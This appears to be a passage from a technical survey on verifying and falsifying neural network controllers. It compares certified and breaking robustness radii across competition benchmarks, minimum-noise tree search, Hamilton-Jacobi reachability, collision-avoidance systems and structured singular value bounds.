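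The ARCH-COMP competition, whose verification results the previous section covered, also has a falsification category. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares eight tools with uniform random sampling, with ten attempts per problem and usually up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. The table shows four hard problems. It adds two methods from Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' comparison: their own LLM-Falsifier, and FReaK, which competed in 2025 but not in 2026. Each entry gives the number of successful attempts and, after the comma, the average number of simulations in those attempts.

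| Method | Car's speed limit | Minimum time in first gear | Gap between the last two of five cars | Neural magnet controller, looser tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 | 1, 923 | 0 | 0 |
| ATheNA (hand-designed scores) | 0 | 5, 390 | 2, 618 | – |
| ForeSee (tree search) | 8, 473 | 10, 34 | 8, 523 | 9, 326 |
| CRLFal (reinforcement learning) | 10, 31 | 10, 41 | 8, 44 | – |
| FReaK (surrogate and reachability) | 10, 5 | 10, 9 | 10, 177 | 10, 31 |
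| LLM-Falsifier (language model) | 10, 1 | 0 | 5, 59 | 0 |

CRLFal and LLM-Falsifier had only 100 simulations per attempt, and CRLFal searched a more restricted set of inputs, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

The methods differ in where they get their guidance:

- ATheNA's developers study each model and write an extra score by hand, for example one that rewards a certain pattern of throttle settings. For the first-gear problem they used only the handwritten score. A poor score can do harm, however. On a similar problem with fourth gear, ATheNA failed in all ten attempts and random sampling succeeded in three.
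- CRLFal trains an adversary by reinforcement learning. The adversary chooses the input step by step, and its reward depends on how much the latest part of the run contributed to a violation.
- FReaK fits a linear model to simulated runs, after transforming the variables so that a linear model fits better. It computes the reachable set of this model and selects the run in it that comes closest to a violation. Here reachability analysis guides the search, but FReaK still has to test the selected run on the real simulator.
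- LLM-Falsifier gives a language model the specification, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the results of the latest runs, including the moment that determined the score. GPT-5 mini, the model behind the results in the table, broke the speed limit on its first try every time.

Much of the language model's advantage comes from the input names. With a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, and inputs that were numbered rather than named "throttle" and "brake", the speed-limit problem took 25 simulations on average and one attempt failed. With the names and the specification, it took 1.4. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression (2026)* instead learns equations for the system from data and solves an optimal control problem to find an input that violates the specification.

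Only the last column of the table involves a neural network controller, which moves a levitating magnet to a requested position. After each change in the request, the magnet must settle within a tolerance that has a fixed part and a part proportional to the requested position. With a proportional part of 3%, random sampling found a violation in all ten attempts, after 39 simulations on average, which was faster than ForeSee. At 4%, it found none. Violations are rarer under the looser tolerance, and random sampling is the first method to become less effective as they become rarer. Violations also become rarer as a search for a breaking radius approaches the true radius, with the same effect on random sampling.

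The result also depends on which inputs a search is allowed to try. In the competition's second format, the request takes exactly three constant values. With this format and the 4% tolerance, random sampling succeeded in four of ten attempts, while GLLMPro, a tool based on GPT-5, succeeded in all ten, using 170 simulations on average. LLM-Falsifier failed on the same controller, but it had a different input format and a much smaller budget, so its failure does not show that language models are unsuited to this problem.

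These benchmarks measure how fast a tool finds any violation within a fixed input range. An engineer can use such a tool to find a breaking radius by bisecting on the width of the range, but a tool that is fast on a wide range may do poorly on a narrow one.

### Confirming a violation

A search for the smallest disturbance is designed to end near the limit, where small numerical errors matter most. In the three-step drift example, gusts of 0.5643 m per step break the 1 m limit by only 0.025 mm.

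Simulation errors can be much larger than that. The simplest method, forward Euler, assumes that all rates of change stay constant during each time step. Suppose a load on a 25 cm cable swings without friction from a starting angle of 5 degrees and must stay within 5.5 degrees. The real swing never exceeds 5 degrees, but forward Euler with 0.01-second steps makes it grow to 6.1 degrees within a second, an apparent violation. With 0.001-second steps, the simulated swing reaches only 5.1 degrees in the same time. The discrete-time versions of the verification benchmarks that Sasaki and colleagues describe also use forward Euler, so a violation in one of them does not always occur in the continuous system.

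Set-based simulation avoids this problem. The tool fixes the initial state and the disturbance to the values that the search found, then computes an enclosure that accounts for all rounding and integration errors. If the entire enclosure lies in the unsafe region at some moment, the violation is certain. If the enclosure only partly overlaps that region, the result is inconclusive, and the engineer can try smaller time steps or a slightly larger disturbance. Since the enclosure covers only one run, it usually stays far narrower than one that covers a whole initial set.

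In the 2026 competition, CORA and JuliaReach confirmed violations on the double pendulum and the airplane. JuliaReach did so without an elaborate search, by starting both systems at the highest allowed value of every state variable. The double pendulum left its permitted range within 18 control periods (0.36 seconds), and the airplane within seven (0.7 seconds). CROWN-Reach falsified the same two benchmarks by ordinary simulation.

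The falsification category has a weaker check, in which an organiser simulates the submitted inputs again on a separate platform, but this still revealed several discrepancies. For example, FalCAuN evaluates runs only at separate points in time. If a specification requires something to happen eventually and it happens between two of those points, the tool can report a violation that did not occur. Khandait and colleagues found another case, in which the throttle angle had to stay below 61.2 degrees. It did so in the original runs, but the exported file rounded it to exactly 61.2, which made the input invalid. A breaking radius should therefore come with the full disturbance sequence at the simulator's precision.

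## Exact minimum-noise search for controllers with a finite set of actions

Sensor noise disturbs a closed loop in a different way from wind. Wind pushes the drone itself, while noise changes only what the controller reads. The network then chooses its command from a false position, and the drone moves from its true one. If the controller can choose only among a few fixed actions, a single algorithm can find both the certified and the breaking radius for this kind of disturbance, and the two are almost equal. Krish, Mata and colleagues (2024), in *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems*, published by Cambridge University Press, model the loop as

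x(k+1) = f(x(k), N(x(k) + δ(k))),

where δ(k) is the noise at step k and N is the network together with the rule that turns its output into an action. They express the noise on each sensor as a percentage of that sensor's range. The size of a noise sequence is the largest percentage on any sensor at any step.

### The search tree

Noise reaches the plant only through the action. If 2% noise and 3% noise both make an aircraft turn left, it ends up in the same state either way. A controller with five actions can therefore lead to only five next states from any given state, however the noise varies. The algorithm calculates each of them exactly and needs no enclosure of the plant:

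1. Start from the initial state and run the network without noise. The action it chooses is a branch that needs no noise.
2. For every other action, find the least noise that makes the network choose it. A neural network verifier checks whether any reading within a given distance of the true one produces that action, and bisection narrows this distance down to 0.01% of the sensor range.
3. Put all these branches on a list, together with the noise they need.
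4. Take the branch that needs the least noise off the list and simulate one step of the plant. If the new state is unsafe, stop. If it is safe and the run has not reached its maximum length, repeat steps 1 to 3 from there.

The noise needed for the whole run is the largest amount on any of its branches. (The printed pseudocode stores every threshold under the noise-free action, so an implementation has to store each one under its own action instead.)

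Suppose a drone starts 0.3 m to the right of its line and must stay within 1.5 m of it for two steps. If its sensor shows a drift to the right, the controller moves the drone 1 m to the left. Otherwise, it moves the drone 1 m to the right. The search takes the branches in this order:

| Drift before (m) | Action | Noise needed (m) | Drift after (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | left | 0 | −0.7 | safe, continue |
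| −0.7 | right | 0 | 0.3 | safe, end of horizon |
| 0.3 | right | 0.3 | 1.3 | safe, continue |
| 1.3 | left | 0 | 0.3 | safe, end of horizon |
| −0.7 | left | 0.7 | −1.7 | unsafe, stop |

The true radius is 0.7 m, but simpler methods give other answers. An attack that causes a wrong action at every step needs 1.3 m of noise, because the first wrong action takes the drone to 1.3 m on the right, where the sensor has to be off by that much to cause another. Checking whether noise can change any action in the normal run certifies only 0.3 m. Interval arithmetic can't certify more than that either. With 0.3 m of noise, the drift after one step is either −0.7 or 1.3 m, but an interval also includes every value in between, and after the second step it stretches from −1.7 to 2.3 m.

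### Why the result is the minimum

The search cannot return a run that needs 0.7 m of noise if another unsafe run needs only 0.6 m. No branch of the 0.6 m run needs more than 0.6 m. Its first branch is on the list from the start, and each time the search takes one of its branches, the next one joins the list. Until that run is complete, the list always contains a branch that needs at most 0.6 m, and the search takes it before any branch that needs 0.7 m. The search would therefore complete the 0.6 m run before the 0.7 m run and stop there.

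The same argument gives a certified radius if the search stops early. Every unsafe run that the search has not yet found still has a branch on the list, so it needs at least the minimum noise of any branch on the list. In the example, stopping after the second row certifies 0.3 m. Stopping after the fourth certifies 0.7 m, before the search has found any violation. The minimum noise on the list may later fall, as in the fourth row, but the earlier bound still holds, so the certified radius is the highest minimum reached so far.

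If the search finishes with every query answered, the certified radius and the breaking radius differ by at most the bisection tolerance. For each action, the verifier has found a false reading that makes the controller choose that action and has proved that slightly less noise cannot do so. These results give lower and upper bounds on the noise needed for each action. The lower bounds determine the certified radius, and the upper bounds determine the breaking radius.

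Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, built a tree of possible runs and explored it in order of noise size before Krish and colleagues introduced their method, which they call the first general-purpose one for this problem. Instead of using a verifier, Wu and colleagues average the network's action scores over many randomly perturbed readings. The averaged scores change only gradually, so a formula can give a noise size below which the action can't change. This also works for video games with image inputs. However, the guarantee applies to the averaged controller, holds only with a chosen probability and concerns the total reward. The formula gives only a lower bound on the noise needed to change the action, so Wu and colleagues ran separate attacks to check how tight their results were. Over a wide range of noise sizes, the certified reward equalled the reward under attack.

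### Results from 2024

Krish and colleagues tested four systems. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In Dubins Rejoin, an aircraft flies in formation with a leader. Cart Pole and Lunar Lander are standard reinforcement learning tasks.

| System | Actions | Violation | Least noise found | Equivalent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | within 500 ft of the other aircraft | 0.63% | 385 ft in distance and 2.3° in each angle |
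| Dubins Rejoin | 16 | within 150 ft of the leader | 7.2% | up to 72 ft in position |
| Cart Pole | 2 | pole tilts more than 12° or cart leaves its track | 1.6% | 0.8° in pole angle, among others |
| Lunar Lander | 4 | lands outside the pad or drifts too far sideways | 0.1% | 0.01 units in position |

The abstract's claim that deviations under 1% cause failures holds only for ACAS Xu and Lunar Lander. For Dubins Rejoin, the text gives 7.1% and the results table gives 7.2%. The largest position error is 71.55 ft on a range of 1,000 ft, or 7.155%, which truncates to the first figure and rounds to the second. Two of the published conversions are wrong. The ACAS Xu angle errors are printed as about 0.04 degrees but must be in radians, and the Cart Pole angle is ten times too large.

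The percentages cannot be used to rank the four controllers, because they depend on the range assigned to each sensor and on where the runs start. The lander in the 0.1% run starts 0.45 units from the centre of the pad, and the pad's edge is 0.5 units from the centre, so a small mistake is enough to make it miss.

For ACAS Xu, the search runs backwards from a collision. For each action, it calculates the state one second earlier and the noise that would have made the network choose that action there. It stops when it reaches a state from which the controller would have reported no conflict twice in a row. Searching backwards suits ACAS Xu because there are far fewer collision states than starting states. It also needs no maximum run length, since a collision can always be traced back to a safe start if the noise is large enough.

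Repeating the search with noise on only some sensors shows which matter most. Noise on the bearing to the other aircraft alone can cause a collision at 1.38% (5 degrees). Noise on the other aircraft's heading alone must reach 2.25%, and noise on the distance alone must exceed 10%. In most unsafe runs of ACAS Xu and Dubins Rejoin, more than three quarters of the steps needed some noise. No run on any of the four systems became unsafe from noise at a single step.

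### How far a weak attack can overstate robustness

Krish and colleagues also ran three published attacks on the Cart Pole controller in 50 trials for which the tree search had found a minimum noise of 1.6%. The Strategic Attack (2017) uses gradients to change the reading only when the controller strongly prefers one action. The Critical Point Attack (2020) uses a prediction model to choose the most damaging consecutive steps. The MDP Attack (2021) trains a second network as an adversary, whose reward is the negative of the controller's.

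| Method | Noise at first success | Noise at success in all trials |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| MDP Attack | 1.65% | 2.5% |
| Critical Point Attack | 13.2% | 18.5% |
| Strategic Attack | 14.7% | 23.9% |

A tester who used only the Strategic Attack, with noise of up to 14%, would have seen no failures in 50 trials and might have overestimated the limit by a factor of almost nine. The learned adversary came within about 3% of the minimum, but nobody could have known that without the tree search.

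The comparison is somewhat unfair to the two weaker attacks, which were designed to disturb as few steps as possible rather than to minimize noise. Even so, the tree search needed to disturb only six steps in some runs, while those attacks needed about eight.

### Limits of the tree search

The guarantee covers one initial state, or one collision state if the search runs backwards. To find the most vulnerable state, Krish and colleagues add an outer loop of Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next state to test. On ACAS Xu, this method needed about 110 searches to get close to the lowest known value, while random sampling needed more than 200. But it often settled at 0.65% and missed the 0.63% found on a uniform grid, because the model assumes that values change smoothly between states, but they jump near the minimum. For the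 whole set of collision states, 0.63% is only a breaking radius, because an untested state may need less noise.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found other flight conditions that lead to collisions with perfect sensors, even though the simulated intruder flies straight and the controlled aircraft follows every command instantly. The true safe radius for sensor noise over the full operating range is therefore zero. The 0.63% applies to the fixed speeds that Krish and colleagues chose and to starting states that are safe without noise.

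Bak and Tran cover whole sets of states by rounding the aircraft's state to a grid before the network receives it. They divide all collision states into cells and trace each cell backwards, one second at a time. Since each cell has only finitely many rounded predecessors, they can run the network on every one instead of using a verifier. They proved the rounded system safe for a narrower range of speeds of the controlled aircraft. They did not include sensor noise, so the proof does not give a noise radius.

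The horizon also limits the forward searches. Krish and colleagues capped Cart Pole runs at 15 steps, and they report the Lunar Lander cap as 15 steps in one place and 30 in another. Each Cart Pole step lasts 0.02 seconds, so the 1.6% result covers only 0.3 seconds, and the true radius may be smaller over a longer horizon.

Longer horizons quickly increase the computation required. Two actions over 15 steps allow 32,768 sequences, but four actions over 30 steps allow about 10^18. The search skips all branches that need more noise than the final answer, so it may explore only a small tree for a fragile controller, but for a robust one it must first go through many harmless mistakes. Each new state also requires many verifier queries, since bisection from 100% down to 0.01% takes 14 queries per alternative action, or 210 per state for Dubins Rejoin.

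The same growth affects reachability tools when the actions are discrete. In *Verisig* (2018), verifying a quadrotor over 30 steps required the tool to follow every possible sequence of actions. Most parts of the initial set took less than 30 minutes to verify, but the number of sequences could grow exponentially with the horizon.

Faster verifiers can reduce the time per query. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) compares tools on single decisions under sensor noise, using controllers for the same four tasks. Tools that propagate bounds, such as α,β-CROWN, scale better than exact solvers as the number of queries grows. For properties over many steps, the survey finds no standard benchmarks and identifies scalability as the main bottleneck.

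### Plant disturbances and continuous actions

The search is exact because each action leads to a single next state. With wind or an unknown payload, slightly different gusts or masses lead to different states under the same action, so each branch would lead to a set of states that the tool would have to enclose. Exploring the branches in order of disturbance size would still give a certified radius, but an enclosure that touches the unsafe region would no longer prove a violation.

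With continuous actions, a state has infinitely many branches. Dubins Rejoin originally had continuous controls, and Krish and colleagues trained a version with four rudder and four throttle settings. When they gave the original continuous controller the false readings that had made the discrete controller collide, the aircraft came close to the 150 ft limit but never crossed it. So 7.2% is not a breaking radius for the continuous controller, and it isn't a certified radius either, because the proof concerns a different network. Eight settings per control would approximate the original better but would raise the number of possible ten-step action sequences from about 10^12 to 10^18.

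Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can handle continuous actions, plant disturbances and all starting states at once. For a given noise bound, it returns every starting state from which a failure is possible, whereas the tree search finds the minimum noise that causes a failure from one given starting state. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies the method to controllers whose state estimate may be wrong by a bounded amount e.

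The method first defines a safety margin l(x), such as the distance from state x to the nearest failure state, with negative values inside the failure set. The value V(x, t) is the smallest margin that the worst errors and disturbances can force between time t and the end of the horizon. At the end, V equals l. From there, a solver works backwards in time on a grid of states, using the equation

min{∂V/∂t + H, l − V} = 0, with H = min over e and d of ∇V · f(x, N(x + e), d).

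Here f is the state's rate of change, d is the plant disturbance, and H is the rate at which V changes along the run when e and d reduce it as fast as possible. A starting state is safe if its value is positive.

For simple controllers, the solver can calculate H exactly, apart from the grid's numerical error. For neural networks, Lin and colleagues use α,β-CROWN to bound the possible commands at each grid point. They assume that any command within these bounds may occur, so the result is conservative.

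Their first example is an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the runway's centreline for 20 seconds. A neural network estimates its position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula steers it. Lin and colleagues set the error bound so that it covers a chosen share of the errors the network made on test images, then raise that share. The aircraft is safe from its starting position up to a share of 99.68% and unsafe at 99.7%. About three in a thousand of the test errors were larger than the certified bound, and the proof does not cover them. Each calculation took at most two seconds on a grid of about a million points, so a bisection with ten queries would take about 20 seconds.

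In the second example, a rover drives in the dark, and its position error grows by 0.1 m per second in each direction until it switches on its headlights. The method calculates how long the rover can safely keep its headlights off from each state, and this time is a certified radius measured in seconds. Lin and colleagues also simulated 10,000 random runs from every grid point with a conventional controller. The estimated unsafe region hardly changed after the first 1,000 runs but left out many unsafe states that the exact calculation found, so a stable estimate does not show that random testing has found the worst case.

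The Hamilton-Jacobi method was compared with NNV 2.0, a later version of the tool in the braking examples, on a neural network controller and a single obstacle. NNV's unsafe region was 1.9 times as large for a horizon of half a second and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds, because of the wrapping effect of its boxes. A more precise NNV setting reduced the ratio at one second from 2.4 to 2.0 but was impractical for longer horizons. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores for all horizons, while the Hamilton-Jacobi method took less than half a minute on a graphics processor.

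The method's main computational burden is the grid. In the rover example with several obstacles, the grid covered three state variables and time with 100 million points, and bounding the network's commands on it took about half an hour. At 100 points per variable, the quadrotor benchmark's twelve state variables would require 10^24 points, far too many to store.

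## What the gap between the two numbers shows

The tree search can bring the certified and breaking radii almost together, but only for sensor noise and controllers with a few fixed actions. Most other closed loops leave a gap. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) measured a large one in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, using the mountain car, a standard test problem. A car in a valley has to reach the top of a hill, but its engine is too weak to climb directly, so it must rock back and forth to gain speed. Its position p and velocity v change at each step as follows:

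p ← p + v
v ← v + 0.0015(u + δ) − 0.0025 cos(3p).

The command u is −1 (full left), 0 or 1 (full right), and the disturbance δ can take any value from −w to w at every step. The car may start anywhere between p = −1.2 and p = 0.6, with a velocity of up to 0.07 in either direction, and must reach p = 0.6. The controller, a ReLU network with five hidden layers of 30 neurons each, scores the three commands.

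For the proof, Julian and Kochenderfer divided the possible states into 341,523 rectangular cells. The network verifier ReluVal took 73 seconds to determine which commands the network could produce in each cell. For each cell and command, they calculated a polygon containing every possible next state and marked all cells it touches as reachable. They started with all cells and repeated this step. For w up to 0.25, eventually only cells at the goal remained, which proves that the car always reaches the goal.

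In 10,000 simulated runs from random starting points, with a disturbance of size w that always opposed the engine, the car reached the goal for all w below 0.5. Random disturbances made no difference at any size tested. The true radius is at least 0.25, and the simulations suggest, but do not prove, that it is near 0.5.

Both numbers are open to doubt. At full power, the opposing disturbance turns u into (1 − w)u, so it has the same effect as cutting the engine's power by a fraction w. The simulations therefore tested one simple pattern from many starting points. Julian and Kochenderfer call this pattern the worst case, but they did not show that it is. For example, a disturbance that first helps the car and then opposes it might lead the network to start a climb that the car can't finish.

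They attribute part of the gap to over-approximation in the proof and expect smaller cells to reduce it. At p = 0.4, on the last part of the climb, a car at rest that accelerates to the right gains 0.00059 in velocity per step without a disturbance, but may gain as little as 0.00022 with w = 0.25. If a cell's velocity range is wider than this gain, some of its states may lead back into the same cell, and the tool can't rule out that the car stays there forever. Larger disturbances reduce the gain, so they require smaller cells.

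### Loose proof, weak search or different problems

A wide gap can arise because the proof is loose, the search is weak, or the two computations address different problems. The two numbers alone don't show which. In the three-step drift example, interval arithmetic certifies gusts of up to 0.139 m per step. Suppose a random search finds that gusts of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.7 m push the drone just past its 1 m limit. The breaking radius is then 0.8 m, and the true radius could be anywhere between 0.139 and 0.8 m.

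More computation can narrow this down. If the tool splits the drifts into eight pieces at every step, the certified radius rises to 0.484, so the original proof was loose by at least 0.345. If a better search finds that three equal gusts of 0.5643 m are enough, the original search was off by at least 0.235. But a certified radius that stays the same after refinement may still be too low, because the engineer may have refined the wrong thing. In this example, splitting only the initial set can never certify more than 0.208, however fine the pieces. A longer search that finds nothing smaller may also have missed the same disturbances as the first.

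A more precise verifier can also reveal a loose proof, without smaller cells. Junnarkar and colleagues tested a pendulum whose actual motor torque may differ from the command by up to a quarter. For the same controller, their method based on quadratic inequalities certified a region with an area of 0.80, and α,β-CROWN certified 6.0. Where smaller cells are an option, they can also settle whether individual states belong to the set being computed. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) analyses a neural network that models the motion of a car at 6 m/s in a 3.5 m lane. The method looks for the states from which some sequence of steering commands can keep the car in its lane indefinitely. It leaves some states undecided, but this undecided set shrinks as the cells become finer.

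On the search side, switching to a better method can reveal far smaller violations, as it did for the CarCircle and Cart Pole controllers.

An engineer can check whether both computations address the same problem by replaying the violation in the reachability tool's model. The replay can use set-based simulation, which can also confirm violations. If the run is safe in the tool's model, the two models differ.

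The pendulum benchmark on which immrax disagreed with the other tools illustrates this. The pendulum must be within 1 radian of upright after half a second. Sasaki and colleagues report that immrax, which lets the network react continuously, simulated a run that started at 1.175 radians and missed this deadline. The other three tools proved that the same start is safe when the network updates at the prescribed interval.

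A replay reveals a mismatch only if the search allowed something that the proof excluded. It does not detect conditions that the proof covers but the search leaves out. Suppose the proof for the over-correcting drone from the first section covers changing gusts, but the search covers only steady wind, which the drone tolerates better. Every violation the search finds is then valid in the tool's model, so the replay succeeds. But the gap stays at 0.67 m or more, no matter how precise the proof is or how long the search runs. The engineer therefore also has to compare the two problem statements item by item, including the timing of the controller.

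### Narrow brackets for a collision-avoidance system

The brackets are much narrower for VerticalCAS, which Julian and Kochenderfer based loosely on an early prototype of the airliner collision avoidance system ACAS X. Once per second, one of nine small networks chooses an advisory for the pilot, such as "do not descend" or "climb at least 1,500 feet per minute". The disturbance is the pilot's acceleration, which is not known when the advisory is chosen. The two aircraft must be at least 100 ft apart vertically when they lose horizontal separation.

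The 2019 proof used 3.65 million cells, and analysing the networks took 175 processor-hours. The proof succeeded when pilots followed ordinary advisories with an acceleration between g/4 and g/3, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. It failed when pilots could accelerate at up to g/2, because the reachable set overlapped the collision zone. The largest acceleration the tool can certify therefore lies between g/3 and g/2. The true limit may be higher, because an overlap does not prove that a collision is possible, and Julian and Kochenderfer do not show a run that ends in a collision at g/2.

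The proof also assumed that pilots react immediately. When pilots could still be following any advisory from the previous three seconds, safety was no longer guaranteed, even with the original accelerations. Julian and Kochenderfer explain how this could lead to a collision. An aircraft slightly below the other one receives an advisory to descend, but its pilot keeps climbing for a few seconds and ends up above it. The system now advises a climb, just as the pilot begins to follow the old advisory to descend. This can repeat until the aircraft collide. Adding a rule that the system may reverse its advice only once restored the guarantee, even with the delay.

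In the 2026 competition, the tools started with the aircraft 129 to 133 ft above the other one and descending at one of four speeds. The aircraft had to stay more than 100 ft above it for ten seconds. Sasaki and colleagues report these results for CORA:

| Initial climb rate (ft/s) | Pilot always chooses the middle acceleration | Pilot always chooses the worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | verified | verified |
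| −22.5 | verified | falsified |
| −25.5 | falsified | falsified |
| −28.5 | falsified | falsified |

CROWN-Reach returned the same eight verdicts, and JuliaReach, which was run only for the middle acceleration, returned the same four verdicts there. Each analysis took at most 0.4 seconds. If a faster descent is never safer, the limit is between 22.5 and 25.5 ft/s for the middle acceleration and between 19.5 and 22.5 ft/s for the worst one. A few more runs at intermediate speeds could narrow both ranges.

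The violations at 25.5 ft/s provide little evidence about the networks, because even a perfect system would break the limit at that speed. If the aircraft starts 129 ft above the other one, descending at s ft/s, and immediately accelerates upward at a ft/s², the separation after k seconds is 129 − sk + ak²/2 ft. With s = 25.5 and the strongest acceleration in the benchmark, g/3 (about 10.7 ft/s²), the separation after two seconds is 99.5 ft. At 22.5 ft/s, the outcome depends on the advisory. A pilot who responds to an ordinary climb advisory with g/4 gets as close as 97.7 ft, but a "strengthen climb" advisory, which the benchmark's pilots follow with g/3, would keep the aircraft at least 105 ft apart.

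The "verified" results in the last column also cover only a pilot who always chooses the "worst" acceleration, meaning the one that brings the aircraft closest at that moment. One that keeps them farther apart at first could still lead to worse advice later, so these results don't prove the full specification, which covers every combination of the pilot's choices. The violations still count against the full specification, because the pilot may make the choices that lead to them.

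These violations are consistent with the 2019 proof because the 2019 study requires vertical separation only at the moment the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The competition requires it from the first second, about 25 seconds earlier.

### What a narrow gap leaves open

A precise answer for one model can be wrong for another, as with the VerticalCAS proof, which fails when pilots respond late. A narrow gap can also mislead within a single model if the search looks for failures of the proof method instead of failures of the controller.

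Junnarkar and colleagues found practically no gap for their initial pendulum controller, with both areas at 8.2, but this was the limit of one particular proof rather than of the controller. When they left the controller unchanged and trained only the auxiliary function used in the proof, they certified an area of 10.8. They searched for states that violate the conditions on this function, and the pendulum does not necessarily fail from such a state.

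A small gap, 12.5 against 13.1, appeared after they trained the controller too. They attribute it to the verifier, whose bounds are less precise for the more complicated trained function. This is plausible, but a gradient-based search can also miss violations, so the gap alone does not confirm their explanation. Running both computations for longer would show which number changes.

*Testing Between the Test Cases* combines proofs and driving tests for four small networks that steer a simulated car by camera. The proof bounds the steering error in individual images, but the specification concerns the lane, which the car leaves if it drifts more than 0.668 m from the centre. The study connects the two with a simplified model of the car:

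y = v²T²Δδ / (2L).

Here y is the sideways drift, v is the speed (8.94 m/s), L is the wheelbase (3.005 m), Δδ is the steering error, and T is how long the error lasts. The study fits T to driving data from a simulated highway and obtains a maximum steering error of 0.84 degrees, which corresponds to a T of about 1.85 seconds. If an error of that size lasted three seconds, the car would drift 1.76 m. The bound on the steering error is rigorous, but translating it into lane departures depends on the fitted T.

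The disturbance model can matter just as much. The study first tried a standard fog formula that reproduced the simulator's foggy images fairly well, but abandoned it because the networks reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. A breaking radius for the formula's fog could have been very precise and still far too low for the simulator's.

### The same bracket in linear control

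Engineers have used similar brackets for linear control systems since the 1980s. They collect the uncertain parameters in a matrix Δ and describe the rest of the loop by a matrix M, which depends on frequency. The loop is on the edge of instability when det(I − MΔ) = 0. The structured singular value is

μ(M) = 1 / min{σ̄(Δ) : det(I − MΔ) = 0},

where σ̄(Δ) measures the size of Δ. If all uncertain quantities are real constants, this is simply the largest change in any of them. The true radius for stability is 1 divided by the largest μ over all frequencies.

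For example, suppose a drone is designed to correct half its drift at each step, but its motors respond with a strength of 1 + δ instead of 1. The drift is then multiplied by 0.5 − 0.5δ at each step. The smallest change that stops the drift from shrinking is δ = −1, when the motors fail completely, so the true radius and μ are both 1.

Since μ is an inverse, an upper bound on it gives a certified radius and a lower bound gives a breaking radius. *Bounded Real Lemma and structured singular value versus diagonal scaling* (2014) notes that computing μ exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is efficient on all large problems, and that the gap between μ and its usual upper bound can be arbitrarily large. *Data-Driven Estimation of Structured Singular Values* (2025) explains that searches for lower bounds climb to a local maximum of a function of Δ. Every local maximum gives a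 valid lower bound on μ, but a higher one may exist elsewhere.

The gap is often small. Roos, Lesprier and Biannic (2015), in *Systems Modeling Analysis and Control (SMAC) Toolbox*, compared both bounds on 36 systems, including aircraft, satellites and a hard disk drive. For the seven systems whose uncertainties include neglected dynamics, the upper bound exceeded the lower one by 0.39% on average. For the other 29, which have only uncertain constants, the average gap was 12.71%, although 19 had practically no gap.

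They split the parameter ranges of the remaining ten systems and recomputed the upper bounds to find out which end was responsible. The table converts some of their results to radii, in units of each system's uncertainty scale.

| System | Breaking radius | Certified radius before splitting | Certified radius after splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher | 1.160 | 0.367 | 1.055 |
| Fighter aircraft | 0.600 | 0.450 | 0.588 |
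| Aeronautical vehicle | 0.617 | 0.506 | 0.617 |
| Rigid aircraft | 5.43 | 4.38 | 5.43 |

The certified radii rose almost to the breaking radii, so the earlier proofs were loose and the searches were nearly exact. Roos and colleagues report that the average gap for the 29 systems fell to 0.42%. ONERA, the French aerospace lab that develops the toolbox, gives 0.95% on its page about the comparison, but both figures support this conclusion.

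This result depends on their choice of search algorithm. On the 29 systems with uncertain constants, the best of the eight algorithms they compared fell short of the best known lower bound by 0.88% on average. The power algorithm, which is part of Matlab's standard toolbox, fell short by 44%. A lower bound that is 44% too low makes the breaking radius 79% too large. An engineer who used only this algorithm could wrongly attribute a wide gap to the proof.

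Splitting can also take a long time. For the launcher, ordinary splitting did not reduce the gap to 10%, but splitting the most influential parameters first did so in 15 minutes. For a biochemical network, the same change cut the time from ten hours to 25 minutes.

The certified radius can also be wrong, because many programs calculate μ only at selected frequencies. If the most dangerous frequency lies between two of them, the reported radius may be larger than the true one. The toolbox avoids this by finding the whole range of frequencies for which each bound is valid.

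These figures concern the stability of linear loops with uncertainties that do not change over time, which is an easier case than the closed loops in the previous sections. They therefore do not show how large the gap should be for a drone with a neural network controller in changing wind.

### Are worst-case disturbances realistic?

An engineer may object that the worst sequence of disturbances never occurs in practice. The gusts that hit a drone aren't chosen to crash it, and random disturbances had no effect on the mountain car. Over 100 steps, random disturbances between −w and w typically add up to about 6w, compared with 100w if they all point the same way.

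But a worst-case sequence can have an ordinary cause. For the mountain car, a disturbance of 0.5 that always opposes the engine has the same effect as halving the engine's power. For a drone that never corrects its drift, the worst sequence of gusts is a steady wind. Julian and Kochenderfer also point out that a safety-critical system must avoid even unlikely failures, so the assumed bound has to be firm.

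The objection is stronger if the analysis includes physically impossible combinations. Suppose a sensor on the drone measures each gust just before it arrives, and the network corrects half the drift and half the measured gust. If the measurement is exact, each gust has half its usual effect, and the true radius in the three-step example is 1.129 m per step. A tool that treats the measured and actual gusts as independent unknowns includes cases where the network corrects for a gust from the left when the real one comes from the right, so it can certify only 0.376 m. A search that makes the same mistake reports a violation just above 0.376 m, but this is a false alarm because the drone withstands gusts three times as strong.

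Control theorists call advance information of this kind disturbance preview. For a lane-keeping car, the disturbance is the curvature of the road, which the camera can detect before the car reaches a bend. Without preview, an analysis may include cases where the network sees a straight road just before the car enters a sharp bend. Researchers who included preview in a search for counterexamples got fewer false alarms and still falsified three neural lane-keeping controllers within minutes.

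Preview makes the result depend on the sensor, so the analysis should include measurement errors. If the drone's gust sensor can be wrong by up to 0.2 m, the true radius falls from 1.129 to 0.929 m per step, still well above the 0.564 m for the drone without the sensor.

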